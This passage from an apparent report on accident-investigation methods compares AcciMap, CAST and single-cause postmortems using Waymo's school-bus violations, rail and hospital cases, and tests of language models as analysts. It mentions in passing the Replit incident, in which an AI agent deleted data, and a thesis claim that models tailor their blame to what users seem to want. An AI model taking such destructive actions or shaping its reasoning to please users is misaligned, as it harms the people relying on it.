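In NHTSA's letter to Waymo, "documents" includes emails, drafts, meeting minutes and diaries. Waymo could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation if it did not answer fully, with a maximum of about $139 million. The daily rate is small for a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. If NHTSA counted an unanswered letter as one violation, the fine would take almost 14 years to reach the maximum. The requests also leave out decisions at the top of the company, such as commercial targets and launch dates.

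The NTSB can subpoena evidence, but it cannot order a recall or fine a company for an unsafe design. Its main product is a public account of the causes, with recommendations. This arrangement is why the Tempe case has an unusually full record. No comparable US agency investigates chatbots or hospital software, and creating one would take more than a law. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warns that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse such incidents. The public would also need some way to see the findings if the underlying records stayed confidential.

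### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights and stop signs showing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo's explanation, filed in December as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is close to a single-cause postmortem. An older feature was designed to keep the cars from holding up buses. A software release that Waymo deployed widely in September changed how the cars predicted what others would do, and the software in some cars then calculated that the car was blocking the school bus and should move. Neither feature was harmful alone. The fix, which Waymo installed in all 3,067 cars by 17 November, made them prioritize staying stopped.

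On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus for what seems to be a different reason. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

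The NTSB's report of these facts leaves the probable cause open, but two days later the trade magazine School Bus Fleet named a single cause in its headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The report also does not explain why the assistant answered as they did. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus by then, which might have suggested to someone watching by video that its signals were off. The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have had only seconds to reply. Waymo's recordings could help distinguish these possibilities, and its engineers could explain why one mistaken word was enough to move a car that had stopped for the bus on its own.

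Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added a 25 March incident to its inquiry. In November, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had fixed the problem, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA (2026) noted that most of the known incidents came after the date of the fix.

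That shows that the fix did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. Waymo dates the first violation of this kind to 22 September 2025, about two months before the fix, and the period after the fix covers almost a year. If the cars met stopped school buses equally often throughout, most of the incidents would fall after the fix even if it had made them five times rarer. To calculate a rate, an investigator needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus, a number NHTSA requested from Waymo in a letter in December 2025.

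The NTSB's final report had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo had its first fix ready within two months of the first violation. A company that waited for the full inquiry before changing anything would leave children at risk for another school year or two. The inquiry can still find what the quick fix missed, and the January incident suggests that it should examine the remote assistants' work.

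### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

Investigators also need records they can trust. When several companies' machines work together, each company has a motive to dispute the others' logs, and ordinary logs cannot prove who wrote an entry or whether somebody has deleted one. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a system in which every agent signs each message it sends and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The system regularly computes a short digital fingerprint of all the messages and gives it to the manufacturer, the operator, the insurer and the regulator. If anyone later changes or removes a message, the fingerprint no longer matches.

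Audita then calculates how far each message was responsible for the outcome. It looks for the smallest set of messages that would have had to be different to prevent the harm, sometimes while holding other facts as they were. Each message in the set gets the grade

1 / (number of messages in the set + number of facts held fixed).

If two agents each tell a robot arm to move, and either command would have injured the worker, removing one command would not prevent the injury, so the set contains both and each gets a grade of 1/2. The simple AcciMap test fails in this case. A missing command, such as a stop that a supervisor should have given, can also get a grade. The grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to one, so a jury could not use them as percentages of fault. Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the incident without it to check that the harm disappears.

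Du and Chen cite a benchmark in which language models read a log to find the agent and step at fault. The models named the right agent at best 53.5 percent of the time, and the right step 14.2 percent. In Du and Chen's own tests, Audita cut such errors to about a third. Its guarantees depend on strong assumptions: the signing keys must stay secret, all influence between the agents must pass through the recorded messages, and the models must run in exactly the same way each time. Models rented over the internet often do not run identically, so repeat runs give only a statistical estimate for them. Du and Chen also write that the EU's logging duty for high-risk systems is already in force, but the postponement covers it.

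Better logs would have helped little with the Replit deletion, because nobody disputes which agent acted. They would help more in a warehouse with robots from three suppliers, where it may be unclear which robot caused an accident. Even there, the logs would start with the first command and omit the earlier meeting where a manager decided to run the robots faster.

If the company had already drawn its control structure for an STPA analysis, the diagram could lead investigators to that meeting, because each arrow represents an exchange that might have left a record they could request, such as an instruction, a test result or a complaint. Few investigators of advanced AI can expect to have such a diagram. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* notes that leading developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic method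 for finding hazards.

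## How reliable and useful the methods are

Two investigators with the same complete records can still reach different conclusions. An added lesson may come from the accident, from the method, which directs the analyst's attention, or from the analyst's experience. Researchers can separate these influences by having several people analyse the same accident, with the same method or different ones, but they have rarely done so. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues say that methods such as AcciMap and CAST have been popular for close to two decades, but *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) lists only three earlier studies of whether the methods give stable and accurate results.

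### Different methods, one accident

In *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012), Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP by applying them to the drowning of six students and their teacher on a guided walk through the Mangatepopo gorge in New Zealand. A different analyst used each method independently, so that one analysis wouldn't influence another, and the results differed significantly. But the differences could have come from the analysts as easily as from the methods.

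Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, had the opposite problem. They studied the derailment of an express train near Grayrigg in north-west England on 23 February 2007, which killed one passenger. The train ran over a set of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another. The bars that kept those rails the right distance apart had failed one after another. Five days earlier, a manager had forgotten to do an inspection that should have revealed the damage, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

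One of the two researchers analysed the derailment with CAST and a version of the Swiss cheese model that Australia's transport investigators use. The other drew an AcciMap. They then reviewed each other's work until they agreed. All three analyses traced the failed points and the missed inspection back to how Network Rail, which runs the tracks, managed maintenance. CAST made the controls and missing feedback more explicit, while the other two methods gave a one-page summary.

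The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because both researchers relied on the same official report and settled their disagreements by discussion. They also skipped the last step of CAST, writing recommendations, so the study shows that the methods can describe an accident in similar terms, but not whether they lead to the same lessons.

Better evidence comes from four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, which Goncalves Filho and colleagues compared in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. Different analysts' lists of causes overlapped by 65 percent when both used CAST and by 38 percent when both used AcciMap. Between the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8 percent. This suggests that the choice of method strongly affects which causes analysts list. Some of the gap may come from wording, since a CAST analyst might write "no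 feedback to the regulator" where an AcciMap analyst writes "regulator did not inspect the ship".

### Different analysts, one method

The most detailed test of agreement used the Uber crash in Tempe. In 2020, thirty safety practitioners in Queensland, Australia, learned AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, and applied each to the crash for an hour. They repeated the exercise four weeks later. The researchers gave them the contributing factors in advance, so that any disagreement would come from how they used the methods.

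For the AcciMap, participants placed 37 factors on eight levels and drew arrows between them. For CAST, they matched 17 factors to the controls and feedback in a finished control structure, then classified each factor by type of failure. The table gives the share of choices in one analysis that also appeared in the other. The comparison between analysts had only ten participants, all with at least five years' experience.

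| Task | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: place factors on levels | 76% | 57% |
| AcciMap: draw arrows | 36% | 27% |
| CAST: match factors to controls and feedback | 66% | 61% |
| CAST: classify the failure | 43% | 56% |

The arrows were the least reliable part of the AcciMaps. An analyst who repeated the task after a month typically reproduced only about a third of them. This is a serious weakness, because the arrows are the main thing an AcciMap adds over a checklist.

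The researchers also calculated a correlation that takes account of the arrows both analysts left out. If *H* is the number of arrows both drew, *F* the number only the first drew, *M* the number only the second drew, and *C* the number neither drew, then the correlation is

(*H* × *C* − *F* × *M*) / √((*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*C* + *F*)(*C* + *M*)).

An invented example shows why correlation is a better measure than counting agreements. With 37 factors, there are 37 × 36 = 1,332 possible arrows. Suppose two analysts each draw 40 arrows and have 12 in common. They agree on 96 percent of the possible arrows, because they both leave out 1,264. The correlation is only 0.28, which better reflects that the two diagrams mostly differ.

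Across both tasks, the correlation between analysts was 0.31 for AcciMap and 0.49 for CAST. The researchers had set 0.8 as the threshold for strong agreement. CAST did better partly because participants received a finished control structure, which they would have to draw themselves in practice. The exercise also left out CAST's central question, why each action made sense at the time. Agreement could be even lower in a real investigation, because investigators must find the factors as well as arrange them. But most participants were new to the methods, and an experienced team with several weeks might do better than one person with an hour.

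*An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare* (Igene, Johnson and Long, 2021) describes a workshop in the Scottish health service in which analysts had to find the factors themselves. Three teams of five practitioners studied a case from an American hospital, where staff had confused two patients with similar names and begun an invasive heart procedure on the wrong one. After an hour's training, each team had two hours to draw an AcciMap and write recommendations.

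The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 arrows, and only one appeared in all three diagrams: staff misidentified the patient, so she received the wrong procedure. No recommendation appeared on all three lists either, although each pair of teams had one in common, such as a clearer policy on patients' consent. An outside review of the same case recommended changing the policy and training on how staff identify patients. None of the teams did, even though all three had named misidentification as a factor. (One team did propose a pause before surgery, which might have included an identity check.)

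The case description contained no evidence about factors outside the hospital, so the teams had to guess what belonged at the top level of their diagrams. Two of them put down waiting-time targets, which are a familiar pressure in the British health service, but nothing in the case suggested that they had affected this American hospital. The teams probably drew on their own work experience. To their credit, they marked these boxes as inferences.

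One possible remedy is a list of standard factors, which Salmon and colleagues recommended adding to AcciMap. In a doctoral thesis, *Development and assessment of the reliability and validity*, Igene (2021) developed such a list for health care and tried it on a case in which a hospital patient received an overdose of the antibiotic Septra. Contrary to the thesis's argument, analysts agreed less with the list than without it, particularly on contributing factors and recommendations. This shows that more categories can give analysts more to disagree about, but the groups were as small as three analysts, so the result does not rule out that another list would help.

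Analysts could agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) compared practitioners' analyses with one by experts and concluded that AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet had not produced satisfactory results. This is a reasonable test of whether training works, but the experts' analysis is also an interpretation, and nobody can check it against a complete list of true causes.

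Using several analysts helps only if they combine their results carefully. Suppose three analysts work independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of finding a real factor and a 20 percent chance of including a spurious one. If they keep everything that any of them found, they catch 94 percent of the real factors but also include 49 percent of the spurious ones. If they keep only what at least two of them found, they catch 65 percent of the real factors and include 10 percent of the spurious ones. A sensible compromise is to accept the factors that at least two analysts found and look for more evidence on the rest. By that standard, many lessons from single-analyst reconstructions, such as those of the Cruise crash and the ChatGPT update, are proposals that still need checking.

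### Where to stop

No method has a firm rule for when to stop adding causes. In 1990 a cockpit windscreen blew out on British Airways flight 5390 after maintenance staff had fitted it with the wrong bolts. The official investigators looked at the airline and its regulator. *Air Accident Analysis with AI* (Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior, 2025) cites another analysis that adds the economic liberalism of the period, airline privatisation and looser government oversight. These may have played a part, but they affected the whole industry, and an airline trying to prevent the next accident cannot change them.

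In practice, an investigator can stop tracing causes when there is no evidence for the next arrow or nobody who could act on it. Underwood and Waterson, for example, left the government level of their Grayrigg AcciMap empty because the official report contained nothing to put there. But evidence may be missing because a company chose not to provide it, so an investigator should record an empty level as an open question, not as a sign that nothing at that level mattered.

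### Hindsight at every level

Hindsight bias remains when analysts look beyond the operator, because they still know the outcome. They can judge managers with the same hindsight, so that every budget cut before the accident looks reckless. Some critics warn that rigid use of the Swiss cheese model leads investigators to blame senior managers for everything and overlook what people at the front line did.

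Asking why an action made sense, as CAST does, is a partial remedy. Another is to look at what happened on days without an accident. Before the Grayrigg derailment, five routine checks of the same points between 14 January and 11 February reported no defects, even though one of the bars broke at around that time. The later inspection that was forgotten seems decisive in hindsight, and it might well have prevented the derailment, because the damage was probably much easier to see by then. The earlier checks are still a reason to ask what inspectors could see, as well as how to make sure they turn up.

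### Finding what the method looks for

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel described this problem in 2009 as "what you look for is what you find". Investigators will find weak defences if their manual tells them to search for them, and they are more likely to list government factors if their diagram has a row for the government. The waiting-time targets in the Scottish workshop are a small example.

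Critics of the Swiss cheese model similarly complain that its row of holes encourages investigators to see a simple sequence. Reason replied in a 2006 paper, with co-authors including Erik Hollnagel, himself a critic of the model. According to Underwood and Waterson's summary, the paper describes an accident as an "unlikely and often unforeseeable conjunction of several contributing factors" from different levels of a system, and says the model was never meant to suggest a fixed sequence or to be a detailed method of analysis.

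This answers the charge that the theory is simplistic, but what investigators find depends on the method built on it, such as HFACS or the Australian version. The findings of single-cause postmortems also depend on the method, since an engineer who looks for a faulty code change is likely to find one. A reasonable safeguard is to use a second method with different weaknesses, since even the eight analyses of the Tempe crash did not all miss the same things.

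### Many causes and nobody responsible

An analysis that spreads the causes over twenty organisations can leave each of them feeling that others were mostly responsible for the accident. The evidence from the Grayrigg derailment is mixed. The official investigation found failings from the front line to the management of maintenance, but Network Rail still received the largest fine since the rail regulator was founded. However, when Underwood and Waterson applied CAST, they had to merge the upper levels of the company into a single box called "Network Rail management", because the official report did not make clear which parts of management had contributed what. A reader could therefore learn that management was at fault without learning which manager should act differently.

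Naming an owner for every recommendation helps only if the recommendation is specific. One team in the Scottish workshop recommended "a full review of systems", which a hospital could carry out without changing anything. The outside review recommended that staff ask patients for their name, date of birth and what they understand they are in hospital for, and anyone can check whether staff do this.

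Organisations sometimes do act on recommendations addressed to several parties. RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigator, wrote in its annual report for 2014 that companies had implemented, or were implementing, every recommendation whose status the regulator had reported to it. One of these asked the whole rail industry to assess the risk that unevenly loaded freight trains would derail. But the rail regulator follows up on recommendations and reports back. Nobody does this for most AI systems, so such recommendations might well have less effect there.

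### Time and repeat accidents

In the Grayrigg analysis, CAST took about twice as long as either of the other methods. Underwood and Waterson attribute this to CAST's larger number of steps and its need for information about the whole system, and they think an AcciMap with its companion charts would have taken just as long. These times exclude the official investigation, which had already collected the evidence. Practitioners in the Scottish workshop also received the facts in advance, and those who answered a questionnaire were on average neutral about whether AcciMap was time-consuming.

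*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) cites Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA takes less time and fewer resources than traditional methods and finds more possible causes. But Leveson developed STPA, and the claim does not cover CAST.

These drawbacks help explain why practice has lagged behind research. Underwood and Waterson's *Systemic accident analysis* (2013) describes a gap between researchers, who expect methods like these to lead to better recommendations, and investigators, who seldom use them. The gap has since narrowed in at least one field. British hospitals long relied on root cause analysis, but in 2021 Igene and colleagues reported that the health service was increasingly using systems methods and that its national investigation branch was using AcciMap.

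There is little evidence that the methods reduce repeat accidents, which would be their most important benefit. Engineering X's *A systems approach to reducing train accident risk*, from a programme of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, credits detailed analysis of causes with helping Network Rail significantly reduce its accident risk between 2014 and 2019. But Network Rail also paid for many improvements during those years, and the analysis covered possible accidents as well as past ones. It is hard to tell how much the analysis contributed because there is no similar railway for comparison.

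*Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models* (Oguz, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft, makes a stronger claim. It cites a study of 508 mining incidents as showing that incidents were significantly more likely to recur when the response addressed only individuals. The study used HFACS to classify the causes of past incidents, which is not enough to establish this. Researchers would need to follow the mines for some time after each incident and allow for the possibility that better-run mines both investigate more thoroughly and have fewer accidents.

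AI companies are well placed to test the methods properly, because minor chatbot failures are far more common than train crashes. A company could randomly assign some types of failure to a short single-cause review and others to AcciMap or CAST, carry out the recommendations from both, and count how often each type recurred over the following year. It would also have to record the hours spent. A clear result would apply only to minor failures, but companies choosing between the methods currently lack even this limited evidence.

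### Language models as analysts

If language models could do the analysis, the effort it takes would matter less, and one analyst could compare dozens of versions. *Root cause analysis of AI safety incidents* (Mylius, 2024), a four-week course project, used language models to infer possible causes from reports of AI incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a later tool with a narrower task, sorting entries in the AI Incident Database by type of risk. A model can often judge the type of risk from the report alone, unlike the causes.

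Nuclear industry researchers Zhang, Sohag and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract causes and effects from written accounts of equipment failures. They note that this is difficult because people describe causes in many ways and few large sets of labelled examples exist. Such a tool could make thousands of old reports searchable. But it extracts only the causes that the writers recorded, so if most of them blamed the operator, most of the causes it finds will be operator error.

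Fowler and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 carry out AcciMap and CAST analyses of flight 5390. They found its text useful but its diagrams inadequate. Its first control structure included only the maintenance technicians and their procedures, and a later version placed air traffic control under the command of the flight crew. The model also got a part number wrong, which is a serious error because the accident began with the wrong bolts.

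The researchers accepted the model's 13 safety constraints without changes, which was probably too generous. The list includes regular training, detailed checklists and a second person to check critical components. These are measures, whereas a constraint in CAST's sense would be that the windscreen must stay in place under cabin pressure. Most of the list would also suit almost any maintenance accident. Investigators had solved the case decades earlier and people had discussed it widely online, so the model may have been repeating the official findings instead of analysing the facts.

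Oguz tested whether language models blame individuals too readily. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each received 144 invented road accidents that varied in details such as the driver's age, the injuries and the purpose of the trip. The models directed nearly 90 percent of their suggestions for preventing such accidents at the wider system, such as employers or road authorities. When asked who was primarily responsible, they named the driver every time for private trips, but named the company in 69 percent of the cases involving delivery drivers. The driver's age and gender made no difference.

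Oguz concludes that the models adapt their reasoning to what the user seems to want. The results allow a milder reading, because prevention and responsibility are different questions, and a careful person could blame a speeding driver and still recommend a safer road. A delivery driver, unlike a private driver, also has an employer who sets the schedule. The more worrying result is that the models named the driver in every private case, whatever the other details. An investigator who asks a model "who was responsible?" is likely to get a single-cause postmortem, while asking "what would prevent this?" is likely to get something closer to an AcciMap.

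The models in both studies are several generations old, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what current models can do. A fair test would give a model the evidence investigators had, but not their conclusions, for an accident that happened after the model's training ended. Researchers could run the model many times, measure how often it draws the same arrows, and compare the result with the 27 percent that human analysts achieved on the Tempe crash.

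Even if runs of one model agreed closely, they could all be making the same mistake, because they share the same training. A stronger model also cannot find out from public sources why a manager approved a release if nobody has published the reason. It could, however, point out which arrows lack evidence and list the records or interviews that would confirm or rule them out, and a human can check every suggestion.
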